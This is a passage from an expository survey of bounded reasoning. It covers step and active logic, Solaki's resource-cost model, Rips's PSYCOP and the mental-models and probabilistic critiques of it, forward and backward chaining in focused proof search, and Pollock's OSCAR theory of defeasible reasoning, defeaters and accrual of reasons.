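Forty of the agent's 42 conclusions at step 1 of the base example are t's, because the rules of SL7 do not take any question into account. When Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis ran their tautology-deriving agent on an IBM PC-AT, they found that theorems accumulated at a very early step and severely slowed the program.

Introspection makes the growth worse. The belief ¬B_0 g contains the sentence B_0 g, which the agent doesn't believe. Taken literally, the introspection rule therefore makes the agent derive one step later that it didn't believe B_0 g, and this new belief contains another sentence the agent doesn't believe. In the base example, the agent adds 44 introspective beliefs at step 1, 46 at step 2, 91 at step 3 and 182 at step 4, and the number doubles at each later step. The published traces leave out these nested beliefs, but Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues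 say that introspection can make the belief set grow exponentially, though it stays finite.

The clock advances by one step whether the agent draws two conclusions or two thousand, though an actual computer would need longer to draw two thousand. Unless the computer can apply all the rules in parallel, step numbers stop matching real time, and a noon deadline set at step 14,400 may arrive well after noon.

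How much the agent may do in one step also affects when it believes g and what it believes about its own past. It reached g at step 2 because one form of modus ponens accepts r and s together. If it first had to derive the sentence "r and s" with a separate rule, it would reach g at step 3 and would then correctly believe that it had lacked g at step 2. In the wise men's case, dividing the steps more finely would change the timing of every announcement that the man in front is waiting for.

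### Limited memory and costly rules

One response to the growth is to limit what the agent can think about at once. *Memory, Reason, and Time* (Elgot-Drapkin, Miller and Perlis, 1991) describes an earlier program with a large long-term memory and a short-term memory that usually holds eight sentences. Sentences in short-term memory bring in associated sentences from long-term memory, which displace the oldest ones. Eight was the smallest size that worked across several domains, and larger sizes worked no better. The program detects a contradiction only when both sentences are in short-term memory together. It can then compare the sentences' source labels and favour, for example, an observation over a deduction.

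With so little room, the order in which sentences arrive matters again. In the base example, there would be 42 conclusions for eight places, and the t's could push out r before the program combines it with s. The authors acknowledge that when too many sentences are waiting, the program needs another way to choose among them. When they and their colleagues extended step logic and renamed it active logic, they brought back a limited short-term memory and let the agent add new expressions to its language.

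Active logic still gives every rule the same duration, an acknowledged simplification. Sonja Smets and Anthia Solaki dropped this assumption in a 2018 model, which Solaki's *The Effort of Reasoning* (2022) extends. Applying each inference rule uses several resources, such as time and memory, and the agent has a limited amount of each. Solaki cites experiments in which people did worse with modus tollens (from φ → ψ and ¬ψ, infer ¬φ) than with modus ponens, so counting steps alone would not show how hard a deduction is.

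The model builds on Hintikka's impossible worlds and allows them to be incomplete as well. When the agent applies a rule, each world that contains the premises gains the conclusion, and the agent discards any world that becomes explicitly contradictory. The agent can apply a rule only if it has that rule and enough capacity to use it, and the model then subtracts the amount used from the agent's capacity.

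Solaki's example has two muddy children, Ann and Ben. Ann knows that if she were clean, Ben would not have answered "no" to the first question, and she has heard him answer "no". She first has to infer the contrapositive, "if Ben answered no, I am muddy", which takes 5 units of time and 2 of memory. Modus ponens then takes 2 of each. Ann starts with 5 units of time and 7 of memory, so after the first inference she has 5 units of memory left but no time. She cannot take the last step, and never finds out that she is muddy. The numbers are illustrative, and Solaki leaves it to psychologists to measure real ones.

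Solaki also excludes knowledge about one's own capacity and inferences from the model, so Ann can run out of time without being able to know that she has. An active-logic agent can notice that time is passing, but it takes one step to make an inference, whether easy or hard.

Solaki's model also does not specify which rules the agent will apply, so an agent that can make only three inferences in the base example may still use them all on t's.

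## Rips's model of human deduction: backward search from a goal

Decades before Solaki's model, the psychologist Lance Rips proposed an account of which rules people apply when they judge whether an argument is valid. On his theory, they take the premises as given and look for a proof, and the conclusion determines many of the steps they try. Rips wrote the theory as a computer program. The first version, ANDS ("A Natural Deduction System"), appeared in his 1983 paper *Cognitive Processes in Propositional Reasoning*. His book *The psychology of proof* (1994) describes its successor, PSYCOP.

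Both programs use natural deduction, a style of proof that logicians developed in the 1930s. It uses rules instead of axioms. Each connective ("and", "or", "if", "not") has rules for introducing it and rules for eliminating it, and one may temporarily suppose a sentence to see what follows. Rips treats the skills of making suppositions and setting subgoals as the core of human deduction.

### Forward rules and backward rules

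PSYCOP runs some rules forward, as soon as their premises are present. From "A and B" it derives A and B separately. It also applies modus ponens, removes double negations, and derives B from "A or B" and "not A". These rules mostly break sentences into their parts, so they soon stop producing new ones.

It uses other rules only backward, to replace a goal:

| Goal | What the search does |
|---|---|
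| A and B | Sets A and B as subgoals |
| A or B | Sets A as a subgoal, and tries B if that fails |
| If A, then B | Supposes A and sets B as a subgoal |
| Not A | Supposes A and looks for a contradiction |

The rule behind the second row is "from A, infer A or B". Johnson-Laird (2010), in *Deductive reasoning*, lists it among the typical rules of psychological theories based on logic. The rule is valid but unworkable when run forward, because B can be any sentence and a single fact therefore has infinitely many conclusions. Even if B must be a sentence the reasoner already has, two facts grow to 6 sentences after one pass, 38 after two and 1,446 after three. Used backward, the rule replaces a goal with a shorter one, so it can't be applied forever.

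PSYCOP also has a backward version of modus ponens, which allows useful inferences that the restriction would otherwise block. Suppose someone knows A and "if A or B, then C", and wants to prove C. Modus ponens can't run forward, because "A or B" is not yet on the list. The backward version finds the conditional that ends in C and sets "A or B" as a subgoal. To prove "A or B", the reasoner then sets A as a subgoal, which is already known, so it derives "A or B" only as a step towards C.

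Other programs similarly divide their rules into forward and backward ones. *Natural deduction* describes F. J. Pelletier's theorem prover THINKER, which has over a dozen of each. Unlike PSYCOP, THINKER has a forward rule for modus tollens. To get from φ → ψ and ¬ψ to ¬φ, PSYCOP has to suppose φ, derive ψ by modus ponens, and detect the contradiction with ¬ψ. These extra steps give a reason why people find modus tollens harder than modus ponens, a difference that Solaki's model takes as given when it assigns costs.

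### A search from start to finish

One of Rips's examples concerns four people in different cities. The premises are:

1. If Betty is in Little Rock, then Ellen is in Hammond.
2. Phoebe is in Tucson and Sandra is in Memphis.

The conclusion is that if Betty is in Little Rock, then Ellen is in Hammond and Sandra is in Memphis. The search proceeds as follows:

| Stage | New assertions | Open subgoals |
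|---|---|---|
| Forward rules split premise 2 | Phoebe is in Tucson. Sandra is in Memphis. | The whole conclusion |
| The backward rule for "if" applies | Suppose Betty is in Little Rock. | Ellen is in Hammond and Sandra is in Memphis |
| Modus ponens runs forward on the supposition | Ellen is in Hammond. | The same |
| The backward rule for "and" applies | None | Ellen is in Hammond; Sandra is in Memphis |
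| Both subgoals match assertions | None | None |

The search stops because no subgoal is open, and the answer is "necessarily true". The sentence about Ellen holds only under the supposition about Betty, so the program stores it separately from the sentence about Sandra, which holds outright. The program never uses the sentence about Phoebe, which corresponds to a t in the base example.

If the conclusion had put Phoebe in Memphis instead of Sandra, one subgoal would have matched nothing. The program would have tried its remaining rules without success and answered "not necessarily true". It would give the same answer if a proof existed but needed a rule it lacked, because it has no separate answer for that case. Konolige's self-queries similarly needed a separate answer for when the search reached its depth limit.

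### From missing rules to acceptance rates

A program with a fixed set of rules always gives the same verdict on an argument, whereas some people accept a given argument and others reject it. Rips therefore assumed that each rule is available on a given occasion with some probability. A person might know a rule but fail to retrieve it, or fail to see that it applies. The same person could then reject an argument one day and accept it the next, unlike in Konolige's model, where a missing rule is permanently missing.

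The argument about Betty uses four rules. If each were available with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and there were no other proof, the chance of finding the proof would be 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If one of the four had an availability of only 0.2, the chance would drop to about 0.15. (These numbers are only for illustration.) Some people also say "necessarily true" without having found a proof. With a for the chance of finding one and c for the chance of accepting the argument anyway, the predicted acceptance rate is

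a + (1 − a)c.

The calculation is harder when an argument has several proofs. Suppose two proofs both need modus ponens, with availability 0.9, and each also needs one rule of its own, with availability 0.5. The chance of finding at least one proof is 0.9 × (1 − 0.5²), or 0.675. Treating the proofs as independent would give almost 0.70, which is too high because both proofs fail when modus ponens is unavailable.

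In Rips's 1983 experiment, people without training in logic read a few dozen valid arguments mixed with invalid ones and judged whether each conclusion had to be true if the premises were. They accepted only about half of the valid arguments, and the rate varied widely between arguments. Rips then chose the availabilities that made the model best fit these rates, and the fitted model predicted the differences between arguments well. The rule that splits an "and" had an availability close to 1, while the rule "from A, infer A or B" had one of the lowest.

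The model's good fit is weaker evidence because the rule availabilities were estimated from the same data used to test it. But the model could still have failed, because it gives each rule the same availability in every argument. Apart from guessing and alternative proofs, it therefore predicts that an argument can't be easier than another that needs only some of its rules. If people had often violated this pattern, no choice of availabilities would have made the model fit.

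A low availability is harder to interpret. Someone might reject the argument "Ann is in Rome, so Ann is in Rome or Ben is in Oslo" because they lack the rule, or because it seems pointless to replace a definite statement with a vaguer one. The fitted availability would be low in either case.

### Recall and response times

Acceptance rates are weak evidence of how people reach their answers, so Rips also studied how people follow and remember proofs. In 1982 Sandra Marcus had found that people recall lines of a proof less well when they hold only under a supposition. This is consistent with a memory that stores suppositions separately, as the model does, although such lines might also be harder to remember simply because people don't take them to be true.

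Rips measured response times on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "Ann and I are both knaves". If Ben were a knight, his statement would be true and he would be a knave, a contradiction. So Ben is a knave and his statement is false, which makes Ann a knight. In a 1989 study, Rips found that people were slower and made more mistakes on puzzles that took his program more steps to solve.

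This is better evidence for a search than acceptance rates alone, but it doesn't show that people search for proofs in particular. A puzzle with more steps often has more possibilities to keep in mind, so theories that don't involve mental proofs can predict a similar result.

PSYCOP also leaves out several limits that matter in such tasks. Strannegård and his co-authors note that working memory and other cognitive resources are bounded in capacity, duration and access time. Rule availability doesn't distinguish between these limits. If people fail on a long argument because they forget a subgoal, fitting the model would probably lower the estimated availability of one of the rules used in the proof.

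### Mental models

The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird rejects the idea that people search for proofs. In *Reasoning by rule or model?*, he treats evaluating a conclusion as the critical step in deduction and contrasts two accounts of how people do it. On Rips's account, they derive the conclusion by formal rules. On the other, they search for a model of the premises (a situation in which the premises are true) in which the conclusion is false.

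For example, suppose the premises are "there is a circle or a triangle, or both" and "there is no circle". The first premise allows three situations: only a circle, only a triangle, or both. The second rules out the two with a circle. The remaining situation has a triangle, so the conclusion "there is a triangle" is valid. On this theory, people find arguments harder when they must keep more situations in mind, and they make mistakes when they overlook one.

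The best evidence against Rips concerns invalid arguments that almost everyone accepts, which Goldvarg and Johnson-Laird, in *Illusions in modal reasoning*, call illusory inferences. In a typical problem, only one of three statements about a hand of cards is true:

- There is a king or an ace, or both.
- There is a queen or an ace, or both.
- There is a jack or a ten, or both.

Most people wrongly say that the hand could contain an ace. An ace would make the first two statements true, and only one of the statements can be true. Johnson-Laird's explanation is that people picture what makes each statement true and neglect that the others must then be false.

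Every rule in PSYCOP is valid, so removing rules can make it miss a proof but can't make it prove a conclusion that doesn't follow from the premises. Missing rules can therefore explain why people reject valid arguments. Neither missing rules nor random guessing can explain why nearly everyone makes the same mistake. A defender of rules can say that people misread "only one of these is true" and then reason correctly from the wrong premises. That is possible, but the error would then come from the misreading rather than the proof search.

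Rips also had the good reply that someone who removes situations containing a circle must follow some procedure, and that this procedure looks a lot like a rule for "or" and "not" in a different notation. He continued the dispute in *Goals for a Theory of Deduction* (1997), a reply to Johnson-Laird. *Logical reasoning* objects to both sides' assumption that a mental logic must consist of inference rules. Logicians also define validity in terms of models, so even good evidence for mental models wouldn't show that people have no mental logic.

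Johnson-Laird also doubts that people extract logical forms from sentences. Formal rules apply to sentences by their form, which can lead to absurd conclusions. For example, someone might ordinarily say "If it rained, it didn't rain hard". Given "it rained hard", modus tollens then yields "it didn't rain". In *Against logical form*, Johnson-Laird describes the history of the field as a move away from mental logic, and cites studies in which people reason about space and time with models rather than formal rules. The model theory has also changed. Khemlani, Byrne and Johnson-Laird (2018) reject both the logical meanings of "if" and "or" and accounts that replace logic with probability.

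### Judging how likely the conclusion is

Oaksford and Chater (2001), in *The probabilistic approach to human reasoning*, argue that people seem irrational in logic experiments because psychologists compare them with the wrong standard. They take "birds fly" to mean that something is likely to fly, given that it is a bird. Learning that the bird is a penguin can lower this probability without making the original statement false. *Human reasoning* describes a broader shift in psychology from classical logic to subjective probability. The central hypothesis of the probabilistic approach is that people take the probability of "if p, then q" to be the probability of q given p.

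This gives a different explanation for the difficulty of modus tollens. Take a hundred cases, 80 of which have p. Of those, 72 also have q. Among the 20 cases without p, 8 have q. Then:

- Modus ponens (p, so q) is right in 72 of 80 cases, or 90%.
- Modus tollens (not q, so not p) is right in 12 of 20 cases, or 60%.
- The fallacy "q, so p" is right in 72 of 80 cases, or 90%.

Someone who judges an argument by how likely its conclusion is would trust modus tollens less than modus ponens, and would see little wrong with the fallacy. PSYCOP also predicts less trust in modus tollens, because its proof takes more steps. The two theories can make different predictions if p becomes rarer while the wording stays the same, since this changes the probabilities but not the proof.

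Rule theories have more trouble explaining the effect of extra information. People who learn "if she has an essay to write, she is in the library" and "she has an essay to write" usually conclude that she is in the library. Many stop drawing this conclusion when they also read "if the library is open, she is in the library". In PSYCOP, a proof still holds after a premise is added. Supporters of mental rules reply that the new sentence makes people doubt the first one, so they no longer reason from the original premises. PSYCOP can't describe this change of mind, which resembles Harman's point that noticing a consequence may lead someone to give up a premise.

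Rips's best answer to the probabilistic account is a 2001 experiment in which some people judged whether arguments were valid and others judged how strongly the premises supported the conclusions. Suppose a car runs into a brick wall. It is likely to stop, but that doesn't follow logically. If we add the absurd premise that the car speeds up whenever it hits a wall, it follows that the car speeds up. People who judged validity tended to favour the valid but absurd arguments, while people who judged strength tended to favour the plausible but invalid ones. A single scale of probability, applied in the same way in both tasks, can't produce this reversal. The result supports the view that people can look for a proof when asked to, though it doesn't show how often they do this in everyday life.

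The two accounts also treat unfinished reasoning differently. A person who judges probabilities can raise their confidence a little for every relevant consideration. In PSYCOP, someone who has met nine of ten subgoals has no proof, and the model doesn't turn that progress into a credence of, say, 0.8.

### What proof theory adds about direction

Rips assigned a direction to each rule. Proof theorists have since shown that, for reasoning like that in the base example, a single set of rules can be used in either direction, depending on a setting. The idea builds on focusing, a method that Jean-Marc Andreoli published in 1992.

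Focusing limits the order in which a search may take its steps. Some steps are safe, meaning they never replace a provable goal with an unprovable one, so the search can take them at once and never reconsider them. For example, if "if A, then B" is provable, then B is provable after supposing A. Other steps involve a choice that may be wrong. Replacing the goal "A or B" with A is a mistake if only B is provable. When no safe steps remain, the search picks one sentence and breaks down only that sentence until it reaches an atomic sentence (one with no connectives) or a safe step.

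Each atomic sentence also has a polarity, positive or negative, which determines what happens when the search reaches it. Suppose the search has picked the rule p → r. To use it, the search must establish p and then make use of r. There are two simple cases:

- If p and r are both negative, r must be the current goal. The search replaces this goal with p, which is backward chaining.
- If both are positive, p must already be among the facts. The search adds r to the facts and keeps its goal, which is forward chaining.

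Chaudhuri, Pfenning and Price proved this correspondence in *A logical characterization of forward and backward chaining in the inverse method* (2008). They showed that the inverse method, which builds proofs from axioms toward the goal, can chain backward as well as forward if given the right polarities. They also showed that the two kinds of chaining differ in the structure of the proofs rather than in how a particular program runs. In *Focusing and Polarization in Intuitionistic Logic* (2007), Liang and Miller study the same choices in intuitionistic logic, where "p or not p" is not generally provable.

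The polarities can also be mixed to avoid distractions. In the base example, if the forty t's are negative and everything else is positive, the search can use the rule p → t1 only when p is a fact and t1 is the goal. Since the goal is g, the search never uses this rule. It still derives r, s and g by forward chaining, but no t's. If we add the forty rules of the form u → g and make the u's positive, the search ignores those as well, because no u is ever a fact. However, someone must know which sentences are distractions before assigning the polarities.

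Polarity has no effect on which sentences are provable. *Deciding equivalence with sums and the empty type* (2016) states that the search remains complete whichever polarities are chosen, as long as each atomic sentence has the same polarity throughout. If an atomic sentence were positive in one place and negative in another, the system would treat the two occurrences as different sentences and couldn't derive one from the other.

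Backward chaining can take far more steps than forward chaining. Miller (2021), in *A Survey of the Proof-Theoretic Foundations of Logic Programming*, uses the example of the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. With negative atoms there is only one focused proof of the nth number, and its size grows exponentially with n. To prove the thirtieth number, backward chaining must first prove the 29th and the 28th, but the proof of the 29th contains its own proof of the 28th, and so on. The full proof has about 2.7 million goals. Forward chaining can calculate each number once and reuse it, which takes 29 steps from the first two numbers. A backward search that saved its results would avoid most of the repetition, but it would need memory to store them.

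With a limit of a thousand steps, a forward reasoner can therefore believe the correct value of the thirtieth Fibonacci number, while a purely backward one can't reach it. Focusing can also save effort in either direction. In *Focusing the inverse method for linear logic*, Chaudhuri and Pfenning found that their focused forward search was considerably faster than the unfocused version.

The direction of search also affects whether a reasoner can discover that it has no proof. *Disproving Using the Inverse Method by Iterative Refinement of Finite Approximations*, by Brock-Nannestad and Chaudhuri, notes that when a goal is unprovable, forward search can keep deriving new consequences, even in trivial theories where backward search soon fails. Suppose a reasoner knows that 0 is even and that adding 2 to an even number gives another. Asked whether Betty is in Little Rock, a forward reasoner could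 list even numbers forever. A backward reasoner finds no rule that concludes anything about Betty and stops at once. Brock-Nannestad and Chaudhuri replace the infinite range of numbers with a finite approximation, so that forward search also runs out of new consequences.

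## Pollock's OSCAR: backward search and the weighing of reasons

Every step that PSYCOP takes is logically valid, so no later discovery can overturn a proof it has found. The American philosopher John Pollock thought that little reasoning outside mathematics is like this. Someone who sees an object that looks red concludes that it is red, and someone who parked a car an hour ago concludes that it is still there. Both conclusions are sensible, but neither follows logically from the evidence, and new evidence could overturn them. Pollock called such steps defeasible and wrote a program, OSCAR, that combines them with ordinary deduction. Prakken and Horty report in *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument* that Pollock had the main idea in 1979 but did not publish it until 1987, because he knew nothing about AI and assumed that nobody would be interested.

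### Searching from both ends

OSCAR starts with premises, percepts (what its sensors deliver, such as "Fred looks red") and queries. Pollock calls a question the program is trying to answer an "interest". According to Pollock's *Perceiving and Reasoning about a Changing World*, the program reasons forward from premises and percepts and backward from interests, and each subgoal becomes a new interest.

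As in Rips's theory, each rule has a direction that keeps it from producing useless sentences. The rule for perception ("if it looks as if P, conclude P") runs forward. The rule for persistence, which allows one to conclude that whatever was true at an earlier time is still true later, runs backward, because running it forward would produce conclusions about infinitely many later moments from a single fact. OSCAR therefore uses it only when it has an interest in a particular moment. Even then, it doesn't search earlier moments for a suitable fact, but waits for other reasoning to supply one.

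When OSCAR draws a defeasible conclusion, it also adopts an interest in whatever would defeat that conclusion. Pollock illustrates this with a run in which the query is what colour Fred has at cycle 50 of the program:

1. At cycle 1, Fred looks red. OSCAR concludes that Fred is red at cycle 1, with strength 0.98.
2. The persistence rule gives "Fred is red at cycle 50", with strength 0.904. This answers the query for the time being.
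3. OSCAR adopts an interest in "Fred is not red at cycle 50", because this would defeat its answer.
4. At cycle 30, Fred looks blue. OSCAR projects this forward too, and concludes that Fred is blue, and so not red, at cycle 50.

The two projections conflict, and the newer one wins because persistence weakens with time. Over Δt cycles its strength is (2ρ − 1)^Δt, where ρ is the probability that a property lasts one more cycle. Pollock set ρ to 0.999, so the blue projection has a strength of about 0.96 after 20 cycles, compared with 0.904 for the older red one.

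In the base example, suppose all the arrows are defeasible rules that run backward. OSCAR then reaches g in three inferences and, like any backward search, ignores the t's. But for each inference, OSCAR also looks for a reason to deny the conclusion and a reason to doubt that the premises support it in this case. It therefore has six more interests than a program that searches only for a proof, and each one can start a long search of its own.

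### Defeaters and the inference graph

These two questions correspond to Pollock's two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the connection between the original reason and the conclusion. For example, red lights shining on an object that looks red are an undercutting defeater. They make its appearance a poor reason to think it is red, but they are no reason to think it isn't, since red objects also look red in red light. Only defeasible steps can have defeaters, because someone who accepts the premises of a deduction can't reject just the conclusion.

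OSCAR records its reasoning in an inference graph whose nodes are premises and conclusions. Support links connect a conclusion to the nodes from which OSCAR inferred it, and defeat links connect a defeater to its target. Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, explains why we can't define an undefeated conclusion as one whose supporting nodes are all undefeated and whose defeaters are all defeated. Suppose Jones says that it is raining and Smith, who is equally reliable, says that it isn't. Under this definition, we would need to know the status of "it isn't raining" to find the status of "it is raining", and the other way round.

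In the mid-1990s Pollock's solution was to consider every labelling of the graph that obeys the rule and labels as many nodes as possible. OSCAR believes a conclusion only if all these labellings mark it as undefeated. With Jones and Smith there are two labellings, one favouring each witness, so OSCAR believes neither. The same method handles a fair lottery with a million tickets. For each ticket there is an excellent reason to believe that it will lose, but an equally good argument that it will win, because some ticket must win and there are excellent reasons to believe that all the others will lose. OSCAR therefore doesn't conclude that any particular ticket will lose.

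Some arguments defeat themselves. Suppose Robert says that the elephant beside him looks pink. People usually tell the truth, so it looks pink, and therefore it probably is pink. But Robert becomes unreliable around pink elephants. Accepting his testimony gives us a reason to reject it, and if we reject it, that reason disappears. No labelling can mark the step from his testimony as either defeated or undefeated, so every labelling leaves it blank and OSCAR doesn't believe that the elephant is pink. Pollock notes that some rival theories require a complete labelling. None exists here, so under those theories this one argument affects every unrelated conclusion in the graph.

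### Beliefs that further search can remove

Pollock (2007), in *OSCAR*, argues that a reasoner could wait forever if it waited until it knew that a conclusion had no undefeated defeaters. OSCAR uses first-order logic, the logic of "every" and "some", and Church's theorem implies that there is no general method for deciding whether a sentence follows from given premises in that logic. So there is no general method for deciding whether an argument for a defeater exists. OSCAR therefore builds arguments without waiting for the search for defeaters to finish. It works out which conclusions are undefeated in the graph it has so far, and believes those for now.

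Pollock calls this kind of reasoning doubly defeasible. New information can lead an agent to give up a belief, as in most theories of default reasoning, but so can further reasoning about information it already has. *Justification and Defeat* therefore makes justified belief depend on both the agent's premises and how far it has reasoned from them.

To see this in the base example, add the rule

(t7 and q) → "p does not guarantee r".

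OSCAR can derive g before it has looked for any defeaters, and it then believes g. Later it follows up its interest in an undercutter for the step from p to r. It derives t7 from p, combines it with q, and adds the undercutter to its graph. This leaves r and g without undefeated support, so OSCAR gives up both, even though it has received no new evidence. If it later finds a defeater for the undercutter, it will believe r and g again.

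In the deduction model, more reasoning can't remove a belief, and an SL7 agent drops one only after deriving a direct contradiction. OSCAR, however, gives up g without any reason to think g is false. OSCAR also helps with Harman's problem of the reasoner who notices that ψ, a consequence of its beliefs, is absurd. If OSCAR has a strong argument against ψ, it can reason back to an argument against φ, and the strengths of the arguments help determine which belief it gives up.

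### The strength of an argument with several premises

So far all arguments have been equally strong, except those about Fred. Suppose now that p has strength 0.9 and q has 0.8, and that applying the rules doesn't reduce strength. Then r has strength 0.9 and s has 0.8. Pollock's weakest-link rule makes an argument as strong as its weakest premise or reason, so g has strength 0.8. A reasoner that treated the strengths as probabilities, and p and q as independent, would multiply them and get 0.72.

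The probability calculus alone gives neither number. If p has probability 0.9 and q has 0.8, the probability that both are true can be anything from 0.7 to 0.8, depending on how they are related. The weakest-link rule therefore gives the most optimistic value in this range. (Pollock's strengths aren't quite probabilities. In his work on perception he maps a probability r to a strength of 2(r − 0.5), so that an even chance has strength 0. The weakest link is the same on either scale.)

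Pollock's older argument for the rule, from his 1995 book, is about an engineer who calculates the size of a girder from a hundred independent measurements. If each has a 0.99 probability of being correct, the probability that all are correct is only about 0.37, yet the engineer doesn't hesitate to use the result. Pollock concludes that deduction from justified beliefs yields justified beliefs, however many premises it uses. He then extends the rule to defeasible steps. Given a defeasible reason P for Q, one can suppose P, infer Q, and conclude "if P, then Q" with the strength of that reason. Any defeasible argument then becomes a deduction from its premises and conditionals of this kind.

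However, the engineer's confidence has other explanations. Measurement errors are usually small and partly cancel out, and engineers add a safety margin. If a single wrong measurement could bring down the bridge, a 63% chance of at least one would be a strong reason not to build it.

Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning and Degrees of Justification* (2010), gives a different argument, based on the limits of the reasoner. He rejects the view that degrees of justification are probabilities, because it brings back logical omniscience. On that view, people would have been fully justified in believing Fermat's last theorem before Andrew Wiles proved it. He holds instead that the strength of a belief should depend on the arguments the reasoner has actually constructed. A background process calculates this strength, and people are aware only of the result, just as they see objects without knowing how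 the visual system recognises them. This process has to be fast enough to keep up with the reasoning.

Pollock argues that multiplication can't meet this condition, because the process would have to determine which conclusions are independent. If it multiplied blindly, "p and p" would get 0.81 although p has 0.9. Similarly, "p and q" would get 0.72, but joining it to "q and p" would give about 0.52, although the result is equivalent to "p and q". To avoid this, the process would have to test whether sentences are equivalent, which taking the minimum doesn't require. Some equivalences are obvious and others are very hard to find, with no sharp line between them. In first-order logic, no general method can always tell whether two sentences are equivalent, and even in the simpler logic of "and", "or" and "not" the test can take far too long.

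This is a good argument against multiplying by the true degree of dependence, but a cruder method might also be fast enough. The process could trace each conclusion back to its premises and count each premise only once when multiplying. It would give 0.72 to both "p and q" and the longer sentence, since they rest on the same two premises. It would still give wrong values when two differently worded premises are equivalent or otherwise related, but taking the minimum also gives wrong values when the premises are independent.

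### Two arguments for the same conclusion

Now suppose that OSCAR finds a second argument for g, with strength 0.7. Pollock holds that g keeps the strength of its best argument, 0.8. If the two arguments were independent, and g were false only if both failed, g would get 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.94. The accrual of reasons is the view that several arguments together can support a conclusion more strongly than the best of them does alone. Most people find this view obvious, but Pollock consistently rejected it.

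In his 2001 paper, Pollock gives the example of two people, Brown and Smith, who both report that the president of Fredonia has been assassinated. Whether their agreement makes the news more credible depends on what we know about such reports. Two matching reports are more reliable than one if speakers in the community make their statements independently, but less reliable if speakers tend to confirm each other only when they are making something up. So no fixed formula can calculate the joint strength of two reports from their individual strengths. Instead, we use a separate argument based on how often people are right when they agree.

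In 2010 Pollock added a clear case in which agreement between two people makes their claim less credible. Bill and Stew are each reliable, but when they are together and both say something surprising, they are probably playing a joke. If both say that it is raining in Tucson in June, one should doubt it, although either of them alone would have been believable.

He also discusses a harder case, in which nobody knows how reliable the combined evidence is. Herman's symptoms give a probability of 0.6 that he is lactose intolerant. A positive result on one test alone would raise this to 0.7, and a positive result on another test alone would raise it to 0.75. Nobody has studied people who test positive on both. Most of us would still be more confident after two positive results than after one, and Pollock admits that knowledge of the joint probability can't explain this.

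His own work from 2007 contains a possible explanation. If a is the starting probability, and r and s are the probabilities given each piece of evidence alone, Pollock takes it as defeasibly reasonable to expect the probability given both to be

Y(r, s : a) = rs(1 − a) / (a(1 − r − s) + rs).

For Herman this gives about 0.82. OSCAR could then use a single argument based on that estimate, without any general principle of accrual. The formula also shows that the figure of 0.94 for g leaves out g's starting probability. If that were 0.5, two pieces of evidence that separately give 0.8 and 0.7 would together give about 0.90. If it were 0.75, they would together give only about 0.76, because the second piece of evidence would lower g's probability from 0.75 to 0.7 on its own.

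Pollock's other argument is also about computation. Someone can derive p from "p and q" and then again from "q and p", but the second derivation shouldn't make p more credible. A process that gave a conclusion more credibility for additional arguments would have to detect such duplicates however different they look, which again raises the problem of recognising equivalent sentences. Taking the maximum avoids this problem. He also claims that separate built-in rules for the same conclusion would make a reasoner less efficient, so people's second reasons are almost always statistical and can take joint reliability into account.

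### Defeaters that only weaken

In 1995 Pollock held that a defeater weaker than its target has no effect, so an argument of strength 0.7 against g would leave an argument of strength 0.8 for g unchanged. By 2001 he thought that the weaker argument would reduce the strength of g.

A comparison of two lotteries convinced Pollock. In the first, which has ten tickets, ticket 1 has a one-in-a-million chance of winning and the others have about one in nine each. It seems very reasonable to conclude that ticket 1 will lose. In the second, which has 10,000 tickets, ticket 1 has the same tiny chance, but every other ticket is also very unlikely to win. The conclusion that ticket 1 will lose now seems less secure, although the direct reason for it hasn't changed. The opposing argument, that all the other tickets will lose and so ticket 1 must win, is much stronger than before, though still the weaker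 of the two.

Pollock calls such weaker defeaters diminishers. He assumes that raising the strengths of an argument and its defeater by the same amount makes no difference to the result. It then follows that an argument of strength x with a defeater of strength y supports its conclusion to degree x − y, or 0 if y is at least x. In the example, g would go from 0.8 to 0.1. (His scale in that paper has no upper limit, so these numbers only illustrate the subtraction.)

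The new theory also allows two weak defeaters to succeed together. Suppose an insurer knows that Helen is a woman and that 3% of female drivers have an accident each year. The insurer also believes, with a little less certainty, that she is a reckless driver, and 10% of reckless female drivers have accidents each year. The belief that she is reckless supports an estimate of 10%, which rebuts the estimate of 3%. The same belief also undercuts the argument for 3%, because that argument leaves out relevant information. Both defeaters depend on this less certain belief, so they are slightly weaker than the argument they attack. If that argument has strength 0.9 and each defeater has 0.8, neither defeater is enough alone, but the insurer should clearly use 10%. Pollock's theory subtracts the strengths of both defeaters, which leaves the argument for 3% with no strength.

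This makes the theory oddly lopsided, because two reasons against a conclusion can add up while two reasons for it can't. Pollock noticed the resemblance to accrual, but pointed out that his rule adds only two defeaters, the strongest that depends on the conclusion under attack, as rebutting defeaters always do, and the strongest that doesn't.

In 2010 Pollock still defended the weakest link and rejected accrual, and he thought that only diminishers required a more complicated treatment of strength. But he allowed one exception to the weakest link, for generalisations from examples. If enough robins had been observed walking, "all robins walk" could be better justified than some of the individual observations. In effect, this lets many weak premises add up within a single inference.

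### Weighing reasons together

Verheij found it surprising that Pollock had called accrual a natural supposition in 1991 and then denied that it exists. In Verheij's theory, a group of arguments can defeat another group even if each member would lose on its own. Modgil and Bench-Capon similarly let a reasoner argue about which sets of arguments to prefer.

Prakken, in *A Study of Accrual of Arguments, with Applications to Evidential Reasoning* (2005), accepts Pollock's point that reasons can interact. Heat and rain may each be a reason not to go jogging, but some runners find the two together less unpleasant than either alone. For others the combination is so pleasant that it becomes a reason to go. Pollock doubted that reasons for belief add up but thought that practical reasons normally do, so the example extends his doubt to practical reasons. Prakken concludes that a theory of accrual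 must let a combination of reasons be weaker than its parts, and must stop the reasoner from using the parts separately once it has combined them. Otherwise someone who knows that Bill and Stew are joking together could still rely on Bill alone.

Prakken disagrees with Pollock about how to represent the combination of reasons. In Pollock's approach, someone writes a separate rule for two witnesses who agree. If one of them turns out to be unreliable, an exception to the rule for single witnesses isn't enough, because the rule for two witnesses still applies. Every rule that covers a combination therefore needs its own exception. People usually do this more simply, by first deciding which witnesses to trust and then considering what those witnesses jointly establish. Prakken makes this a step in the reasoning. The reasoner discards reasons that have an undercutter or a false premise, pools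 the rest for each side, and compares the two pools.

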